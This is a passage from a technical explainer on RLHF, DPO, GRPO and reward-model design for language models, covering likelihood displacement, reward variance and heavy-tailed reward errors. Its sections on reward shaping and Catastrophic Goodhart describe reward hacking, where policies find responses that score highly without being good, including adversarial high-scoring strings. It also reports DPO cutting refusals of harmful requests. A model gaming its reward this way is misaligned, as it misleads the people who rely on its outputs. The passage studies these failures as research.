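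They tested a simplified version on Llama 3.1 8B, with an existing reward model standing in for annotators. It reached higher reward than ordinary sampling at a lower KL divergence, and in one setting it cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40%. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) had studied a similar mixture with one parameter per response and exact gradients. With uniformly chosen pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, the error in each reward difference after T steps is at most 0.588^T, or about 0.005 after ten steps. With the paper's mixtures, convergence is quadratic, so each step roughly squares a small error.

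The approximation is poor when the margin is far from the reward difference. For D and E at the start of training, dividing DPO's bracket by σ′(0) gives 1.99, but the true gap is 6. In their comparison of RLHF and DPO, Shi and colleagues prove a bound on the leftover error that grows with the size of the rewards. They warn that this error can make online DPO converge slowly or even diverge.

With a single label per pair, p is 1 and DPO's weight is β(1 − σ(m)), which shrinks as the margin m grows. Yang and colleagues argue that this shrinking traps DPO when the reference policy strongly favours rejected responses. This barrier is real when β is large but almost absent when β is small. The margin starts at zero whichever response the reference policy favours. Suppose the reference odds of chosen to rejected are 1 to 16. At β = 1, the two responses become equally likely at a margin of 2.77,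 where the weight is about an eighth of its starting value. At β = 0.1, they become equally likely at a margin of 0.277, where the weight has fallen by only 14%.

### Likelihood displacement

As the collapse under single labels showed, DPO can lower its loss while the chosen responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this "likelihood displacement" when the chosen responses become less likely on average.

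This cannot happen to a single pair when each response has its own parameter. It needs parameters that responses share, as they do in a neural network. Write g₊ for ∇log π(chosen) and g₋ for ∇log π(rejected). A small DPO step moves the parameters along g₊ − g₋, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋

If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the larger one, this number is negative. The chosen response then becomes less likely, but the margin still grows because the rejected response's log-probability falls by more.

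The lost probability must go to other answers. For example, a model might have three possible answers, Never, No and Yes, at positions −2, −1 and 1 on a scale of agreement. Each answer's log-probability, before normalising, is a fixed offset plus its position times a hidden number h. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, and a developer trains it to prefer No to Never. Training can widen the log-probability gap between those two answers only by raising h, since No sits above Never on the scale. Raising h by 1 changes the probabilities to 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46. Raising it by 2 widens the gap by exactly 2, as training was meant to do, but also raises the probability of Yes to 0.86.

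Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. In every run, the probability of the preferred token dropped by at least 0.21 at some point. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. In some cases the displacement was harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

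Their theory traces the effect to the model's vectors for tokens and text. A token gains probability in proportion to how well its vector lines up with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point in an unrelated or opposite direction. For longer responses, they derived a similarity score, CHES, which replaces the gradients in the expression above with sums of the model's internal representations and reverses the sign. On subsets of 512 pairs from a public dataset, the chosen responses' probability fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in low-scoring ones. An earlier explanation, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall.

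Safety training with DPO can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each request in a harmful set, and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model was already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term, which trains the model to imitate good answers, also prevented the drop but helped less. However, filtering discards most of the data, because displacement returned when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

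RLHF also updates shared parameters, so a step that separates No from Never could raise the probability of Yes too. But the policy would then start producing Yes, and if the reward model scored it low, training would lower that probability again. DPO on a fixed dataset can't make this correction because no pair contains Yes.

Later work has confirmed the pattern, but researchers still disagree about the cause. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test data after DPO. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the probabilities of the chosen response and a response of similar meaning rose, while those of unrelated responses barely changed. When they trained on a whole dataset, the probabilities of many chosen responses fell, which they attribute partly to updates for one response affecting others. *A Zeroth-Order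 Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute the drop to pairs with similar responses but measure similarity differently. It also cites evidence that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and lost probability is unlikely to go to another correct one.

*ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards in models that handle images and text. Under DPO, the reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. DPO and two variants all finished with a margin of about 27 between chosen and rejected rewards, but their chosen rewards differed, so the margin alone doesn't show what happened to the chosen responses. An implicit reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference policy, so the decline doesn't count as displacement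 by Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the end of training with the start.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL penalty. A response's share of the penalty is π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is negative when π(y) is below π_ref(y) and lowest at π_ref(y)/e, or 37% of the reference probability. Summed over all responses, the penalty can never be negative. But they prove that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. A policy can score better on that objective by making those responses less likely. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, the optimal policy cuts every response in the dataset to 37% of its reference probability or less. The theorem shows that the DPO loss is compatible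 with displacement, but not whether training leads to it.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, has a penalty that is lowest when a response's probability has not changed. In effect it divides β by t = π(y)/π_ref(y), so β grows for a response that is losing probability. The implicit reward becomes β log(t)/t, which peaks at t = e. The loss therefore gives no incentive to make a chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which is a tight limit for a good answer that the reference policy rarely writes. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

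The usual remedy is to add a supervised term that keeps the chosen responses' probability from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probability mostly did not fall when such a term was used, but the study did not test the same set-up without the term.

### Baselines, clipping and group normalisation

The RLHF gradient is an average over everything the policy might write, and developers estimate it from a few samples. PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common for training models to reason, estimate it differently.

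Both subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the sampled response. This leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason that β log Z does, but it reduces noise. In the running example, C's signal at the first step is 0, so sampling C does not change the policy. With the average reward, 0.485, as a baseline, sampling C lowers C's probability. The average update to A's parameter stays at 0.180, and the variance of its single-sample estimate falls from 0.219 to 0.077. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains how PPO extends this to tokens. A second network, the critic, predicts the eventual reward from the text so far, and each token's signal is the improvement over that prediction. Errors in the critic's predictions can bias the update.

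PPO also takes several steps on the same batch of samples, which gradually go out of date. To correct for this, it multiplies each signal by the ratio of the response's (or token's) new probability to its old one. Clipping stops the signal from pushing the ratio further once it has moved more than a set amount, often 0.2, from 1 in the direction the signal favours. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that clipping has no effect on the first step, when the ratio is 1. Zhang is more concerned about large systems whose samples come from older copies of the policy, because the ratios are then extreme from the start and clipping them biases the update. Zhang instead measures the KL penalty against the policy that generated the samples and fits the log-ratio to the reward by least squares, which has the same target and needs no ratio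 weights.

GRPO replaces the critic with a group of G responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the average is harmless, because the result is (G − 1)/G times what subtracting the average of the other responses would give, and the step size can absorb that factor.

The division does change the signal. With two responses per group, the normalised rewards are always +1 and −1, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Only the sign of the log-odds remains. In the running example, GRPO's first step with groups of two would be (0.16, 0.09, −0.25), close to RLHF's. But doubling all three rewards would leave every GRPO update unchanged, while the RLHF optimum would raise A from 0.421 to 0.653.

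In large groups, the update still reflects the sizes of the reward differences. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that it keeps its direction and is only scaled by a positive factor, with an error that shrinks as 1/G. That factor is one over the standard deviation of the rewards, which differs between prompts, so it changes how much each prompt contributes to training. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Bay and Yearick show that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. A small gain on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time then counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no signal, which Bay and Yearick estimate would happen to 44% of groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*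 (2026) adds that the success rates in the remaining mixed groups make hard problems look easier and easy ones harder, and that the division does not remove this bias.

All of this assumes that a response's reward does not depend on the rest of its group. Gao and colleagues study rewards that do, such as a bonus for differing from the other answers. Subtracting the group average then penalises a response for raising the other responses' rewards. With two samples per prompt, the bonus cancels out in GRPO because both responses receive the same amount. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a reward for matching the distribution of human answers to opinion questions. With groups of two, the model trained with GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected baseline, which credits each response with its effect on the whole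 group, reduced the error to 0.08.

Win rates within the group, a natural reward when developers use a preference model, are a milder case. Each win for one response is a loss for another, so subtracting the average only multiplies the win-rate signal by G/(G − 1).

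## Spread, scale and extreme values of the reward

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which ignores the gaps between rewards, although the tilted policy and the RLHF gradient both depend on them. Suppose three reward models all rank A above B above C, and all give A a strength of 4 and C a strength of 1. They disagree only about B. With β = 1 and the usual reference policy, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), they train different policies:

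| Strength of B | First-step change in the parameters of A, B, C | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.145, 0.186, −0.331 | 0.336, 0.454, 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.180, 0.062, −0.243 | 0.421, 0.316, 0.263 |
| 1.1 | 0.216, −0.063, −0.153 | 0.491, 0.202, 0.307 |

Training with the first model raises the probability of B more than that of any other response, and training with the third lowers it, even though all three models would score the same on any accuracy test.

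### Reward variance and the speed of training

The reward variance of a policy π on a prompt is the spread of rewards over the responses that π produces:

V = average over y from π of (r(y) − average reward)²

The variance of the reward also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent samples. It is 0.293 under the reference policy in the middle row of the table.

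A low reward variance V means a small gradient. With one parameter per response, the first RLHF step changes the parameter of y in proportion to π(y)(r(y) − average reward). The squares of these products add up to at most V, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). A reward model that barely separates the responses a policy generates therefore gives the policy almost no training signal.

A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, rule this out for any model that writes text token by token, by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

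constant × V^(−1/3)

V is the variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound holds for improvement measured by any reward, including the true one. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL coefficient, the response length and the network. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

The bound is a lower limit on training time, so the actual time can be longer. Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. Without a KL penalty, dividing every reward by 10 makes training take exactly 10 times as long but raises the bound by a factor of only 4.6.

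### Accurate models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank all responses perfectly and still be useless in practice if its scores vary too little under the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any initial policy with one parameter per response, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, because the model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. There is also an almost completely inaccurate model under which the true reward rises quickly, in a time of order 1/π(y*), where y* is some response whose true reward is well above the initial average. This model gives y* a high score and may get every other comparison wrong. With N possible responses, its accuracy is at most 2/N.

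In the running example, rewards of 0.002, 0.001 and 0 for A, B and C rank every pair correctly. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 put C above B, so they rank two of the three pairs correctly, a fraction of 2/N. Yet a small first training step on the second set raises the true average reward about 39 times as much as a step of the same size on the first.

Razin and colleagues find that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so an accurate model does not necessarily train it badly. Accuracy matters more the longer training runs, because an inaccurate reward eventually leads the policy to bad responses that score well. Accuracy alone is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

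A third theorem shows that the quality of a reward model depends on the policy it trains. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first model's high-scoring response but almost never the second's learns quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. For another policy with the same average true reward, the order reverses. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to any policy cannot capture this dependence.

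### The experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward so that they could measure it. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy and taking the rest from UltraFeedback. A sixth model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. They put all the rewards on a common scale, then trained Pythia 2.8B for six epochs with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline.

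| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. Even training on ArmoRM itself did worse than training on one of the imperfect copies for the first couple of epochs. The copies lost this lead with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell.

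After one epoch, the variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with that rise, at 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from six reward models, one of them deliberately flattened. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so only the flattened model separates their effects.

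A second experiment used four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four, gave the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match.

### Why rescaling does not settle the matter

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², but raising a low variance this way amounts to lowering β and taking larger steps. In the experiment above, variances still differed by a factor of nearly six on a common scale.

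The effect of a reward model's spread on training depends on which answers its scores separate. Suppose a reward model gives gibberish −10 and scores all fluent answers within 0.01 of each other. A policy that writes only fluent answers then gets almost no variance in reward, and scaling the reward up enough to make the gaps of 0.01 count would enlarge the model's errors about those answers by the same factor. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cannot distinguish a prompt on which all the answers are equally good from one on which the reward model misses a real difference.

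More reward variance also doesn't help if it moves the policy toward the wrong responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which responses gain probability during training without a KL penalty. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 50%, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 49%. The average reward is 0.26, so the first step raises the parameter of the best response in proportion to 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 and that of the mediocre one in proportion to 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12. The mediocre response's parameter rises about 16 times as fast, and the policy can stay near that response for an arbitrarily long time.

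If a reward model wrongly scored the mediocre response at 0, training would lower that response's probability from the first step, and only the best response would gain probability. The resulting rewards have less variance than the true ones, yet the error helps training. Other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes. Shang and colleagues also built accuracy measures that weight each mistake by the harm it does to training. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

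### Stretching the reward

Some developers raise the variance deliberately. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rewards in a group of responses with those that have the largest possible variance for the same average, order and allowed range. The top responses get the maximum, the bottom ones get the minimum, and any in between share a single intermediate value. On a scale from 0 to 1, four equally likely responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 would get 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.

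The variance rises from 0.063 to 0.208, and Yang and colleagues report that GRPO then trains faster. However, the rewards are no longer log-odds. The first and second responses now tie, and the gap between the second and third has grown from 0.1 to 0.8.

*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to right-or-wrong rewards and cites the same theory. The theory does not support this if the noise is drawn anew for each sample, because each response keeps the same average reward and the exact gradient does not change. The variance in the theorem is the spread between responses, which this noise cannot increase.

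### Bounding the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compress the reward instead. Reward hacking means that the policy finds responses that score highly without being good. They argue that a reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found high scores to be less trustworthy than low ones. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), samples responses from the reference policy and replaces r(y) with the average of

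σ(r(y) − r(reference response))

According to the reward model, this is the average win rate of y against the reference policy, which IPO also uses as its reward.

They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts and compared each result with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, using another language model as the judge:

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
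| Starting model | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling follows the running mean, so it rises along with the policy's scores.

The table compares policies after a full epoch, by which time the unchanged reward had ruined the model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR improves the best checkpoint of a run only slightly. Its main benefit is a longer period in which it is safe to stop training. On a second dataset, PAR prevented a collapse in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen3 4B did not collapse even with the unchanged reward.

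The explanation for this benefit is less certain. Their theorem limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later tokens. With the γ of 0.999 in their experiments, the limit is one million. Bounding the reward also does not keep the optimal policy near the reference. With their KL coefficient of 0.005, a gap of only 0.1 between the shaped rewards of two responses multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-reward one by exp(20), about 500 million. Their own explanation is likelier, that PPO's critic can learn to predict small rewards more reliably. In line with this, PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

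### Matching the reward to how people will use the model

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies what the reward should be when a system does more than return one sample. It covers best-of-N sampling and worst-of-N, which describes an attacker who tries a harmful request N times and keeps the worst answer. The goal is to maximize the policy's win rate against the reference policy when both go through the same procedure, minus the KL penalty.

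"InfAlign: Inference-aware language model alignment" proves that ordinary RLHF reaches the best policy for any inference-time decoding procedure if the reward is suitably transformed. The existence of such a reward is unsurprising, since every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The paper's formula for it is more useful. It sets the reward of y to the rate at which the win rate after decoding increases with π(y).

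If the system returns a single sample, this rate is the share of the reference policy's responses that y outscores, counting ties as half. This share is called the calibrated reward. It is 0.9 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for C under all three reward models in this section's opening table, because it depends only on how they rank the responses. If no two responses tie, calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every prompt starts with the same reward variance, 1/12. This equalises the speed of learning across prompts, including those on which the reward model's ranking is mostly noise.

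The other procedures use a further transformation of the calibrated reward u. With best-of-4 sampling, exp(10u) performs almost as well as the exact solution. Under this transformation, a small gain at the 90th percentile counts about 55 times as much as the same gain at the median, which makes sense because best-of-4 discards the three weaker samples. Against a worst-of-4 attacker, −exp(−10u) gives the most weight to gains at the bottom of the range.

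The method estimates u from 100 reference responses per prompt. A response that outscores all 100 gets the highest possible reward, so the policy gains nothing by raising its score further. In tests with PaLM 2, a larger reward model judged the answers. Compared with the best existing method at a similar KL divergence, the transformed rewards improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3 percentage points on helpfulness and 8 on summaries, and worst-of-N win rates by up to 5 on harmlessness.

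### Losses that guarantee only the ranking

If only the ranking matters, the reward model can train on a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses ℓ for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant K, where m is the reward difference. If annotators flip a fraction ε of the labels at random, the expected loss on a pair that a truly wins becomes

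(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

For any ε below one half, this has the same minimum as the loss on clean labels. The logistic loss lacks this property. If annotators flip a fifth of the labels in the running example, A beats C 68% of the time instead of 80%, and the best reward difference for that pair falls from 1.386 to 0.754.

They also prove that tilting the reference policy by any reward with the correct ranking raises its average true reward. With such a reward, exp(r/β) rises with the true reward, so tilting moves probability towards better responses. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement. For example, rewards of 0.002, 0.001 and 0 meet its condition but raise the average true reward by only about 0.0004.

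Symmetric losses also leave the gaps between rewards undetermined. The ramp loss, which falls from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1, reaches its minimum whenever each likelier winner's reward is higher by at least 1. Rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 0) both reach this minimum, but with β = 1 the first gives A a probability of 0.529 and the second 0.9997.

Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by putting the policy's implicit reward into these losses, as DPO does with the logistic loss. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the symmetric sigmoid loss won 60.7% of comparisons with reference answers, and the DPO model won 55.5%. With the original labels, they won 63.3% and 60.3%. The theory assumes that the chance of a flip does not depend on the pair, but people confuse similar responses more often than different ones.

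### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward model's score can be treated as the true value of a response plus an error. Rare, very large errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

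Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy raises this chance to 10/t but keeps relative probabilities unchanged among outcomes with error above t, and among the rest. The average error then rises by about 15, whatever t is. The last column repeats the calculation for an error whose chance of exceeding t is exp(−t), where the average rises by 10.

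| t | Chance of a larger error: reference | Chance of a larger error: new policy | KL divergence | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain while barely departing from the reference policy. The policy in the last row behaves like the reference policy except once in 100,000 responses, when it produces a response with an extremely high score. If errors are unrelated to quality, the average true value does not change. No tilted policy exists for such a reward, because the total Z is infinite for every β.

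Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, lowering β towards zero raises it without limit. This result can fail without independence. In their counterexample, the reward model scores unusually good and unusually bad responses correctly but makes large errors on ordinary ones, so the highest scores go to ordinary responses and strong selection by score brings no gain.

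*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B Chat were roughly normal. A search for adversarial strings found a text that Starling 7B scored at 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the language model, and its average reward would rise by about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore possible, but it was not observed in these models. The paper suggests that the usual decline in quality under heavy optimisation may come from errors that depend on quality.

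DPO's implicit reward, r = β log(π/π_ref), cannot have a heavy upper tail under the reference policy. The average of exp(r/β) over π_ref is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, so at most a fraction exp(−x/β) of reference responses can have an implicit reward above x. This bound does not apply to an explicit reward model.

One remedy is a penalty that grows faster for large probability ratios. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over samples from π. It is 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4 in the three rows of the table, so the penalty is higher for rarer and larger errors. They prove that capping this divergence limits the gain in reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions.

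In their experiment, they raised each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking and stretches the extremes. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training, but it stayed much steadier under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. However, β was 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so the higher orders also restrained the policy more, which may explain part of the benefit.

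### One reward for an uncertain score

A developer who has several reward models, or one that outputs a distribution of scores, still needs a single number to train on. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two candidates, both averages over the possible rewards r of a response:

optimistic: β log(average of exp(r/β))

pessimistic: −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

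If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the optimistic reward is μ + σ²/(2β) and the pessimistic reward is μ − σ²/(2β). Suppose B's reward in the running example is equally likely to be 0 or 1.386. The mean is 0.693, and with β = 1 the optimistic reward is 0.916 and the pessimistic reward is 0.470. The tilted policy gives B a probability of 0.366 under the optimistic reward, 0.316 under the mean and 0.270 under the pessimistic reward.

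The optimistic formula follows from control as inference, in which a filter accepts a response with probability proportional to exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, the probability of acceptance is proportional to the average of exp(r/β), and Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of accepted responses. However, conditioning on acceptance also makes high values of r more likely, although writing a response cannot change how good it is. Optimism makes most sense when developers can collect new comparisons, because it leads the policy to try responses whose quality is unknown. If the distribution of r has a heavy upper tail, the optimistic reward is infinite.

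In the pessimistic formula, an adversary chooses the distribution of r to minimize the expected reward plus β times the KL divergence from the believed distribution. This suits training on a fixed reward model, where the policy shifts toward whatever the model overrates and no new labels correct it. As β grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest possible reward. Hahami and colleagues point out that it covers the usual ways of combining several reward models, by their average, their minimum, or their average minus a multiple of the variance.

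The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who trusts the reward distribution and wants to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty should use the distribution's mean. Pessimism then protects against errors in the distribution itself. The degree of pessimism is a separate choice from how far the policy may move, and Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both only for simplicity.

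The shortcut μ − σ²/(2β) can also make the penalty too large. At β = 0.1 it gives B a reward of −1.71, although B's reward cannot be below 0 and the exact formula gives 0.07. With five reward models, the estimate of σ² has a typical error of about 71%. If the models share a mistake, their scores agree, so σ² is small where a penalty would be most useful.

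## How separate and implicit reward models generalise

Annotators compare only a tiny fraction of a policy's possible responses, so the rewards of nearly all other responses must be extrapolated. RLHF does this with an explicit reward model, a network separate from the policy, while DPO uses the policy's implicit reward. Developers can start both from the same language model and fit them to the same preference pairs with the same loss, so that they differ only in how the reward is computed. According to the equivalence theorems, this difference should not matter if both can express the same rewards and the other ideal conditions hold.

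In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models. Both kinds ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly. On new pairs from the same dataset, the explicit models ranked 75.2% correctly and the implicit ones 64.6%.

### The effect of one training pair

As a language model reads a text, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h, which captures much of the meaning. An explicit reward model takes a weighted sum of the representation of the prompt and the complete response, r = u·h. Razin and colleagues work out how one gradient step on a preference pair changes the reward of some new response. They hold h fixed and let only the output weights change, which gives

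change in r(new) = η g h(new)·(h(chosen) − h(rejected))

Here η is the step size, and g = σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) shrinks as the model learns the pair. The words of the new response affect its reward change only through its representation h. If this representation aligns better with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one, the new response's reward rises, even if it shares no words with either.

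An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token, and a language model has separate output weights for every token. Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, Yes, Sure, No and Nope, each with probability 0.25, and annotators prefer Yes to No. With β = 1 and a representation of length 1, a gradient step of size 1 raises the score of Yes by 0.5 and lowers the score of No by 0.5. The probabilities become 0.387 for Yes, 0.143 for No and 0.235 for each of the other two. The implicit rewards of Sure and Nope both fall by 0.06 and remain equal, although Sure means the same as Yes. An explicit reward model might represent Yes, Sure, No and Nope by their degree of agreement, say 1, 0.9, −1 and −0.9. The same step would then make the reward of Sure 1.8 higher than the reward of Nope.

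Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed representations. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least every pair that the direction best separating its training data ranks correctly.

For longer responses, the change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient. When the training response is the chosen one, the coefficient is

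1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0
− P(new token in the training context)
− P(training token in the new context)
+ Σ P(v in the new context) P(v in the training context), over all tokens v

If two synonyms each have probability ½ in both contexts, the coefficient is +½ when the new response uses the same synonym as the chosen response and −½ when it uses the other. Training that raises the probability of one wording therefore lowers the probability of its closest substitutes in similar contexts.

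### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test this, the team took 80 prompts asking whether a model agreed with some statement. They trained reward models on four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no", then tested them on reworded answers, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models ranked every reworded pair correctly. The implicit models got about 2% right, far below chance, as one would expect from negative coefficients for substitutes. However, the training data had only eight fixed answers, so a model could succeed by memorising them. The implicit models should therefore do less badly with real preference data.

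The more realistic test used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and instruction-tuned Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three runs for each. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses in the test set. The team also tested the models on mathematics and code.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
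| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

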